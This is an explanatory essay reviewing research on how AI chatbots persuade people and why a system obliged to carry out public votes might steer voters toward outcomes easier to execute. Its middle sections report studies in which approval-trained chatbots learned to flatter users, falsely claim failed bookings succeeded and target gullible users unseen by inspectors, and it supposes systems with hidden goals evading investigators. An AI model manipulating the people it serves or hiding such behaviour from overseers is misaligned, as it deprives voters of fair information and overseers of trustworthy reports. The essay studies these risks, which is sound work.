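Competitive debaters also train to marshal facts quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with debaters and other human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They registered their plans for all four before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In the first three, a participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human trying to change their mind, without being told which it was.

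The human debaters had a lot of help. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
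| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was 13 to 14 points. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI's lead over the humans was only modestly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points rather than 7.0.

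The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to match their speed and reply length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, some participants talked to a version that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about 55 words. The best estimate of the difference between this version and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of under two points either way.

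Slowing the AI also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of it fell mostly for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less for empathy or enjoyment. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people were persuaded, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, since the share of claims that were false had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

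The evidence that making more claims increases persuasion is weaker than the evidence for the effect of slowing the AI. The researchers randomly assigned speed and length together, and they did not vary the number of claims on its own. A long, instant reply might persuade for other reasons, such as giving the reader less chance to think of objections. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, instructions to use information made some models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. Still, for most models, more facts seem to be the main source of the advantage.

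This is awkward for popular command, because supplying information quickly is what citizens want the system to do. If a country limited the system to 55 words every minute and a half, it might be no more persuasive than a well-prepared human, but it would also be much less useful to a voter with twenty minutes to learn about flood defences. A ban on flattery or emotional appeals would take less away from voters, but it would probably leave most of the system's persuasive advantage in place.

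In these experiments, though, nearly all the information pushed one way. A system that made the cases for flood defences and ageing research at equal length might move many people each way without changing overall opinion much. The size of the effects shows how much the choice of claims could matter, since a persuader that supplies 37 claims has thousands to choose from.

### Do changed opinions lead to changed behaviour?

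A vote is an action, and people don't always act on their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised the share of a small bonus that people gave to the organisation behind the petition by about five percentage points.

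The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few combinations, they could have missed a moderate correlation. The results for filling the conversation with facts are stronger evidence against a link. This strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of the eight at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

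One explanation is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the American election, where the chatbots won over some opponents and made supporters more likely to vote.

A system could win a ballot without changing anyone's mind by raising turnout on one side. Suppose that 5.1 million people favour flood defences, 4.9 million favour research, and 60 per cent of each group normally vote. Research wins if turnout among its supporters rises to 62.5 per cent and turnout in the other group stays the same. That increase of about 2.5 points is close to what Lin and colleagues measured in the United States, although they measured whether people expected to vote, and some may not have voted.

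The fourth of the 2026 experiments against human persuaders also tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the donations were small, so it isn't clear how well these results apply to a vote on something people care about.

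### Influence without instructions to persuade

A chatbot can also shift opinions when it is not openly trying to. Researchers have studied this both by giving chatbots a hidden slant and by testing ordinary chatbots.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots with a hidden political bias could sway people's views. In two experiments, 299 Republicans and Democrats used versions of ChatGPT, some of them biased (GeekWire, *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). One experiment asked about obscure issues such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views, and the other asked people to divide up a public budget. In both, participants moved towards the chatbot's bias, even when it went against their own party. Knowing more about AI gave weak protection, and noticing the bias gave little. The biased chatbots often worked by changing how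 they framed a topic (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*, 2025).

Chatbots can move opinions through framing even when they all use the same facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave accurate budget information, but one framed it to favour a cut, one to favour an increase, and one neutrally. The framing produced statistically significant differences in how much spending participants wanted. This is the closest test of the earlier example, in which an adviser could word the same flood risk in two ways.

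The framing also backfired with some people. About a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring a cut, and over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring an increase, became firmer in their original view. If that pattern is general, an adviser trying to steer a whole electorate would do better to choose a frame for each voter than to use a single slant. But this was an exploratory study of one issue, and 178 of the 514 people it recruited did not finish or did not qualify, so neither finding is very secure.

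The evidence most relevant to popular command concerns ordinary chatbots. Researchers at Yale University tested the summaries that widely used chatbots write in response to simple questions about historical events. The summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions even though nobody had told the chatbots to persuade, according to Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026). The shifts were subtle and happened even when the summaries were accurate, according to Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026).

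Even balanced conversations may change opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59 per cent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 33 per cent after one that always agreed, and 31 per cent after a balanced one. All the participants talked to a chatbot, so a few of these changes may have happened only because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. The changes may also have cancelled out, leaving average opinion unchanged.

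Ordinary chatbots also increase people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet does, according to a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*. This is good news for an adviser whose job is to inform. It is consistent with the Yale result, because a summary can teach someone accurate facts and still shift her opinion by including some facts and not others.

Users may not realize that chatbots are influencing them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reviews research that found people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, so they are less resistant to views they disagree with when a chatbot presents them. It also reports that most large models lean slightly left on average.

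Small effects like these could matter because so many people use chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, including about politics. That figure doesn't show how many ask for help with voting. No study can yet measure chatbots' effect on the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

### Warnings, reluctance and forgetting

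Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had been trained on sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning also included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

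The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28 per cent less persuasive. After reading it, 22 per cent of people gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning. Transcripts show that the warning had this effect because people who read it wrote more and argued back more, not because they lost interest.

The warning, a single screen of text, cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, but almost three-quarters of the effect remained even when people believed that the chatbot was working for the other party. The warning also relied on party loyalty, and a ballot on flood defences and ageing research might have no party line for it to appeal to. A milder notice, which said that AI companies try to correct their models' biases and named no party, reduced persuasion less than the partisan warnings did.

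The experiment also suggests that an adviser can be persuasive without lying, since ChatGPT changed many minds despite instructions not to make up evidence. But it was arguing for positions that most economists share, so the evidence was mostly on its side. We can infer less from the result about how far a truthful chatbot could move people towards a position that the evidence doesn't support.

Many people would rather not have such a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described various kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People in both countries found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy if it was openly persuasive or if it came from an AI. The main difficulty for real campaigns may therefore be getting people to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes,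 which the experiments pay participants to do. Under popular command this barrier would mostly disappear, because voters would come to the system with their own questions and the conversation would look like help.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of 1.9 points is still notable for a single conversation that most people had probably forgotten, but it doesn't justify much alarm about any one chat.

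### From today's chatbots to a superintelligence

A superintelligence could presumably do whatever a chatbot can do in 2026, so the measured effects are a reasonable minimum for how much it could persuade the same people in the same kind of conversation. They don't show whether it would try, or how much more persuasive it could be.

The trend in model size is a poor way to estimate how much a superintelligence could move opinions. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, a model trained with a thousand times as much would move opinions by about 5 points more. But the models behind that trend were all far less capable than a superintelligence, and differences in later training already affected persuasiveness as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power.

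Reading speed may limit how much a superintelligence could gain by making more claims. In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote about 290 words in each of roughly six replies, or about 1,750 words. Reading that at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes more than seven of the 14 minutes, and participants also had to type. A superintelligence couldn't gain much by supplying three times as many claims, because participants wouldn't have time to read them, so it would have to choose better ones. So far, giving models information about the individual has helped very little. This may mean that people's reactions to arguments don't differ much, or only that current models are bad at predicting them. A system that knew a voter's father had dementia and her street had flooded might predict her reactions better.

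Almost all of these experiments also study one or two conversations between an AI and a stranger, who then returns to their usual newspapers and friends. The effects probably fade partly because people hear other views. People who get most of their news and advice from the same system may hear fewer other views, and may have a new conversation before the effect of the last one has worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects. Wise and colleagues describe a small piece of evidence from Glickman and Sharot (2024), who found that repeated contact with a slightly biased AI made people more biased over time, and that contact with an accurate one made them more accurate. People often underestimated the AI's influence on them.

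Measuring the influence would also become harder. Each of these experiments compares people who had a particular conversation with similar people who didn't. Once nearly all ten million voters had consulted the system for years, no unexposed group would be left for comparison. The country could create one by cutting off a random sample of citizens from the system well before a vote, but those citizens would have to rely on whatever other sources of information still existed.

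## Why would an obedient system steer the votes it has to follow?

In most of the persuasion experiments, chatbots changed people's opinions because researchers had told them to. A superintelligence that has to follow public votes might steer voters without being told to, because some voting results would be easier for it to carry out than others.

Developers train AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them towards whatever scores well. Suppose a system earns one point for every monthly decision it carries out in full and on time, which looks like a reasonable measure of obedience. It completes 95 per cent of decisions like funding ageing research, which mostly involve paying out grants, but only 70 per cent of decisions like building flood defences, because landowners object and wet winters stop the work. Over ten years of monthly ballots, the system can expect 99 points if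 voters left to themselves would choose the harder kind of project half the time, and 114 if it can get them to choose the easier kind every time.

The system can raise its score by getting better at building or by getting voters to stop asking for things that are hard to build. The extra 15 points require no disobedience, hidden goal or dislike of embankments.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An algorithm that chooses posts to get clicks can show users what they already like, but it can also change the users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by making people more extreme. His argument is about what an algorithm would gain, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment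 with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat it as an open question whether real recommendation systems have learned harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

### A model of people who change

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and its goal is to maximize the total reward. The rule that assigns rewards stays fixed, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that those wants never change.

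Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds the person's cognitive state, which includes any belief, desire or mood that affects how she would rate the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward rule, and the system's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the world. A voter who is afraid of floods can then score the same embankment differently once she stops worrying. Sometimes no course of action is best according to every version of her that could come about. The mathematics then doesn't determine what the system ought to do, so its designers have to decide which version counts.

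The paper measures influence against a formal version of the no-system baseline. It assumes that the system has some way of doing nothing, and it calls the changes the person would then go through her natural reward evolution. This is a probability distribution over possible paths, since people change unpredictably even when left alone. A system influences her if it changes that distribution. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if and only if every best course of action under the rule changes the distribution.

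This definition covers more than steering. If developers reward a system purely for acting at random, its actions may happen to move people away from the baseline. Under the definition, this is an incentive for influence, even though the system gains nothing from the change.

Doing nothing is also hard to define for an adviser. In one of the paper's examples, a website can show either news or clickbait. Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For the morning summary, doing nothing could mean publishing no summary or listing events in the order they happened, and voters' preferences might develop differently in the two cases.

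### Why influence pays from the third step

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, but if the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and remains one until it stops showing them. The original Bob gives 10 points for each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 for each conspiracy theory. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 for each step at which it leaves him alone and 100 for each conspiracy theory.

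Suppose the score at each step comes from Bob as he is at that step. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points because the original Bob rates it, but every later one gains 100 because Bob is a conspiracy theorist by then.

| Steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

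After two steps, the loss and the gain cancel out, and the system would have done better to leave Bob alone. After three, influencing him puts the system 70 points ahead, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step.

The total of 100 after three steps combines ratings from the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would have given the three conspiracy theories −300 in total and three steps of peace 30. The conspiracy theorist would have given the theories 300 and peace −300.

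Carroll and colleagues point out that using the sum to conclude that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes the two Bobs' points measure the same thing, so that one's gain can make up for the other's loss. They note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. If the ratings settled the matter, each Bob would also have a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could answer −1,000 and the conspiracy theorist 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop there.

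Another of their examples shows that the score can favour influence even when both versions of a person oppose it. A woman normally gives the system 5 points when it leaves her alone and 0 when it acts on her. Acting on her makes her a more generous rater, who gives 25 points when left alone and 20 when acted on. Both versions prefer being left alone by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while acting on her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0, 20 and 25, or 45 in total. If voters rated the system every month, it could gain in the same way by making the whole country easier to please.

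Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and she can't return to the first state once the system has moved her to the second. If the system can get a higher long-run average score per step after moving her than it can without moving her, and it plans far enough ahead, every best plan moves her. Any loss from moving her comes only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

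In the obedience example, converting voters to easier projects gains the system a quarter of a point on each ballot that would otherwise have gone to a harder one. If the system lost ten points by neglecting building work to convert them, it would recover the loss after 40 such ballots. The theorem doesn't show that influencing voters always benefits the system, since they might become harder to please or drift back to their old views.

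An electorate is also easier to steer than Bob in one respect, because the system only has to change enough voters to change the result. When flood defences lead by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million, moving just over one voter in a hundred raises the system's expected score from 0.70 to 0.95. If flood defences led by seven million to three million, it would have to move just over two million people for the same gain. The incentive to steer is therefore strongest in close votes. Carroll and colleagues expect that their model could represent the combined preferences of a society, but do not work this out.

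### Eight rules for serving voters who change

Scoring each step by the preferences a person has at that step is one possible rule. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven others, and each corresponds to a way for the public to command a system.

| Rule for the system | Name in the paper | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfy each month's voters as they are that month | Real-time reward | Favours making voters easier to satisfy |
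| Satisfy the voters as they are at the end | Final reward | Ignores the objections of earlier voters |
| Keep to the founding vote | Initial reward | Locks in old opinions |
| Serve what voters would have wanted without the system | Natural shifts reward | Rules out helping them to improve on those views |
| Satisfy each month's voters, but keep their views on the no-system baseline | Constrained real-time reward | Usually permits only inaction |
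| Consider only the current vote | Myopic reward | Still allows quick forms of influence |
| Serve one chosen version of the voters | Privileged reward | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Do only what every possible version of the voters prefers to inaction | ParetoUD | Often permits only inaction |

If voters judged the system after ten years instead of month by month, they might understand its decisions better, but the only penalty for influence in Bob's case would disappear. The original Bob's −100 would no longer count, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist would raise the system's score even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues note that the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this way of judging. People rate a reply after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions can raise the rating.

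Binding the system to a founding vote wouldn't remove its incentive to steer people, even though it can't change what voters wanted then. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, this rule would have the system keep him one, and turn him back if he recovered. Similarly, suppose the founding voters put flood defences first and their children come to prefer medical research. The system would have an incentive to talk the children out of it, because they might otherwise stop the building. Holding a new founding vote every few years wouldn't necessarily help, since voters whom the system had kept in their old opinions would vote the same way again.

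The founding vote can also give the system a reason to push people away from the opinions it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. If the score depends on his original ambition, the system should encourage him to write and keep him writing even after he comes to hate it. The result is the same if the system serves the preferences he would have had without it, because he would have kept his ambition and never tried the life.

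The baseline rule has further problems. If voters would have grown more ignorant about floods without the system, it would have to follow the preferences they would have had in that ignorance. It would also have to work out what ten million people would have thought without it.

Requiring the system to keep voters on the baseline is stricter, because it forbids all influence. In most of the paper's examples, the system could then only do nothing. Under popular command, it might not even be allowed to carry out a vote, because the result could influence voters. Good embankments, for example, may make voters worry less about floods, even if the system never mentions them.

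Another option is to choose which version of the voters the system should serve. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This may be an attractive ideal, but a system that followed it would obey imaginary voters over real ones whenever the two disagreed, so the choice of version would matter more than any actual vote.

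The last rule in the table is the most cautious, and Carroll and colleagues designed it to avoid such a choice. The system may act, including by influencing voters, only if every version of the voters that could come about would rate its conduct at least as highly as inaction. Among the courses of action that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making things worse for another.

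This often leaves only inaction. Suppose the system could turn the electorate into firm supporters of either flood defences or ageing research. If the research supporters would rather leave the surplus in the bank than spend it on embankments, the system can't build embankments. If the flood supporters would rather leave it there than spend it on laboratories, the system can't fund laboratories either. The surplus stays in the bank, even if nine million people have just voted to spend it. A more persuasive system could bring about more versions of the voters, so more of them could object.

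The rule works better when everyone agrees that inaction is the worst outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a young person can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of that person would prefer either career to staying stuck. If all possible voters similarly preferred either project to an idle surplus, the system could carry out a vote for either one. But the rule wouldn't determine which project to choose. That would depend on the vote, which the system could still influence.

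Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule based only on the scores could get every case right. In their second example, which has the same scores as Bob's, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she is energetic. Many people would approve of the nudge but not of the conspiracy theories, so the difference must come from something other than the scores. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* also describes the difference between counselling people and manipulating them as very hard to pin down, and the problem as unsolved.

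Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in all of these tiny examples, which prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Would a shorter horizon help?

Influence takes time to raise a score, so developers could try shortening the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up its score. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer to achieve, and it can make other kinds lose more score than they gain. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system that rates each step by Bob's preferences at that step does not change his original preferences.

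But a system with a short horizon also misses the long-term drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets attention at first and then makes people distrust the site, so a system that looks one step ahead prefers it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Longer horizons can also make other strategies worthwhile for the system, such as encouraging addictive habits.

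Neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon may reliably make the system safer. In one of the paper's examples, a system that does nothing earns 1 point a step. If it influences the person, it loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the person and might then choose 10, where there is one.

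Under popular command, limiting the system's planning horizon to one ballot would stop it from spending years making voters fond of easy projects, but it could still slant this month's news towards this month's easier option. To prevent that, developers could start scoring the system after the votes are counted, so that it earns points only for how well it carries out a result it can no longer change.

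Even this might not be enough, because training can reward long-term strategies that the system never plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time by predicting how long people would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same strategy as a system that plans ahead. The same could happen with a superintelligence. If developers compared several versions every year and kept the one that had completed the most decisions, they would tend to keep versions whose advice happened to lead to votes that were easy to carry out.

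### Leaving voters' minds out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting the system plan ahead while removing its reward for changing people. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose, and suggest political beliefs as a possible example. Developers can't solve the problem by rewarding good beliefs. There may be no acceptable ranking of political views, and the public may not trust developers to write one.

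Their method starts from a diagram of causes. The system's choice of news story affects voters' views, the views affect which project wins, and the project affects the score. Whenever such a chain runs from an action through voters' views to the score, the system can have an incentive to control those views. To break the chain in the calculation, developers pick a default action, such as a standard news summary, and estimate what voters would think after it. They score every other action as if voters' views had developed that way.

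Suppose the defences would win if voters read the standard summary, but research would win if the summary led with the drug trial. Under the ordinary score, leading with the drug trial gets 0.95 points and the standard summary gets 0.70. The path-specific score is calculated as if the defences win in both cases, so both summaries get 0.70 and the system has no reason to prefer either. It still carries out whatever voters actually decide.

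This removes the incentive to steer, but some influence remains because the system still has to lead with something. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way may still systematically change the delicate part of the world as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, it might usually lead with medical news because people finish reading it.

The method is therefore safe only if voters' views are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at them. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. That argument is weaker in a country where nearly everyone relies on one adviser. Proving that something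 is stable remains an open problem, and according to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender system does not meet the definition.

The method also depends on knowing how voters would have responded to the default. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can reveal this only one step ahead. For later steps, developers would need a model of how public opinion develops, and errors in that model could give the system an incentive to steer opinion after all.

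A more direct approach is to measure the changes in preferences and penalise them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that designers estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, judge whether the shifts are undesirable, and if necessary train it to avoid them. Unlike path-specific scoring, this could catch accidental changes. But someone still has to decide which changes are bad, and that is a political question when the users are voters.

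### What models learn from users' approval

A system may have an incentive to steer votes that its training never leads it to act on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval would produce manipulation in practice. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely, talk to users simulated by AI models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The four settings were therapy, booking travel, advice on risky behaviour, and political questions.

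Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the political conversations, the chatbot worked out a user's opinion from the question and learned to strongly agree with it, however extreme it was. The chatbot was already inclined to agree before the training.

The booking conversations are closer to the case of the embankments. The chatbot's booking tool failed, users couldn't see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Nobody had told it to discourage travel, but it sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It couldn't satisfy the request, so it tried to change what the user wanted.

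In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also made as few as 2 per cent of the users gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An inspector who sampled conversations at random would mostly see the sensible advice. In the close ballot, 2 per cent of the 5.1 million people who favour flood defences is 102,000, just enough to change the result.

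When the researchers added safety training, the chatbot did better on safety tests but kept much of its harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative versions no worse than the original. When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning privately, it sometimes seemed to be planning to manipulate the user, but more often it justified whatever its training had rewarded.

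The experiment's main weakness is that the users weren't real. The researchers wrote the rules that made these users reward bad behaviour, and they say the setting in which users took risks and then had a good time is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people respond similarly.

The nearest evidence from real people is a large 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which a second model chose the most persuasive of a small model's draft replies at each turn of the conversation. The study shows that choosing replies by their likely effect on people can make even a small model much better at changing their minds. Because the gain came from selecting replies, the study doesn't show that a system trained on approval would learn to persuade.

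Flattery and steering would affect a vote differently. A system that learned to agree with everyone would tell supporters of the defences and supporters of research alike that they were right. The result might stay the same, but each side would learn less about the case for the other. A system rewarded for completing projects would have a reason to push both sides toward the same option.

### Slants that have other causes

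Even if developers removed every incentive to make voters easier to satisfy, the system's advice could still be slanted for other reasons.

The system might have aims of its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* cites research in which AI systems that performed perfectly in the situations they had trained on pursued different goals in unfamiliar ones. A system might complete projects for years because that was how it earned its score, then turn out to have another goal, such as expanding its own computing centres. In that case, a better scoring rule might not help, because the system would no longer be aiming at the score.

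The slant might also come from the owner. A company or government that controlled the system could tell it to favour one option, as researchers did in most of the persuasion experiments. Carroll and colleagues observe that developers can already train a system to influence people in a chosen way simply by rewarding that influence, but that training it to avoid unwanted influence is much harder. They also warn that commercial pressures often conflict with users' interests. An investigator might find an owner's instructions, but no one writes down an instruction to make votes easier to obey.

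Finally, the system could pick up a bias from its training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that language models can learn manipulative habits by imitating the human writing they are trained on. They could learn a political slant in the same way. If a system described embankments less favourably because most of the articles it had read did so, it would influence the vote without trying to, even if embankments were easy to build.

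These causes would tend to leave different patterns over many ballots. A system that steers towards easy votes should favour whatever is simplest to carry out, whether left-wing or right-wing, and push hardest when the vote is close. A system following its owner's instructions should favour the owner's interests, and one with an inherited bias should lean the same way whether or not the vote is close. The patterns could overlap, since the owner might also prefer projects that are easy to carry out. A system with its own aims might avoid any pattern if it knew investigators were looking for one.

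## Where does informing citizens end and manipulating them begin?

An investigator who found that a system kept moving votes towards easy projects would have reason to suspect that it was steering voters. She still couldn't say whether it manipulated anyone, because that depends on how it changed people's minds. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and they disagree most when everything the system says is true.

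Three messages about the monthly ballot show the differences. In each case the system would rather fund ageing research, and the message makes research win a vote that flood defences would otherwise have won by 5.1 million to 4.9 million.

- **The false claim.** The system tells voters that a new drug halved the rate of dementia in a large trial. No such trial took place.
- **The selected facts.** The system reports that one drug slowed dementia by a third, and that the northern river hasn't burst its banks for thirty years. Both statements are true. It leaves out four similar drugs that failed and the river's unusually high level last week, because it predicts that these facts would cost research the vote.
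- **The fair briefing.** The system publishes all five trials, the full flood records and the costs of both projects, in wording that both campaigns approve. It predicts that the briefing will move a net 150,000 votes to research, and it does.

Suppose that the woman whose father has dementia reads one of these messages and switches from defences to research.

### Influence that gets round a person's reasoning

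Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts definitions of manipulation into three rough groups. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery and others as pressure.

Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the clearest example of bypassing reason. A message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without weighing the choice. Noggle points out that the real effect is almost certainly much weaker than people imagine. If manipulation had to bypass a person's reasoning completely, guilt trips and emotional blackmail would not count, and neither would the false claim. The woman starts from the false belief that a drug works, but she reasons well from there. Her father might benefit from more drugs like it, so she votes for research.

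A looser definition, which counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, covers too much. Frightening pictures of what smoking does to people work partly through feeling, and so does asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of her own behaviour, but few people call either manipulation. A description of a flooded nursing home might likewise help voters who have never seen a flood take the risk seriously.

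The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues for a more precise version, in which a manipulator works through a person's reasoning. The manipulator interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she makes the wrong choice or makes the right one for a wrong reason. On this account, both the false claim and the selected facts are manipulative, even if research is the better project. The account leaves open which reasons count. A message about the woman's father and her street could be complete if only her own interests matter, but it leaves out something important if she also has moral reasons to care about strangers in the northern valley.

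### Influence that people can't see

An influence can also escape scrutiny by staying hidden. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes an early account of this kind, from the political theorist Alan Ware in 1981. On Ware's account, a manipulator changes what someone chooses, or why, by limiting or structuring her alternatives when she either doesn't know or doesn't understand how this affects her. Ware gives withholding information as an example, which closely fits the case of the selected facts.

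In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation more briefly as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". If the local paper has reported the four failed trials, the woman can find them in a minute, and it is harder to call the system's omission hidden. But if the paper has closed and everyone relies on the system, she can't easily find them, so the same message can become manipulative.

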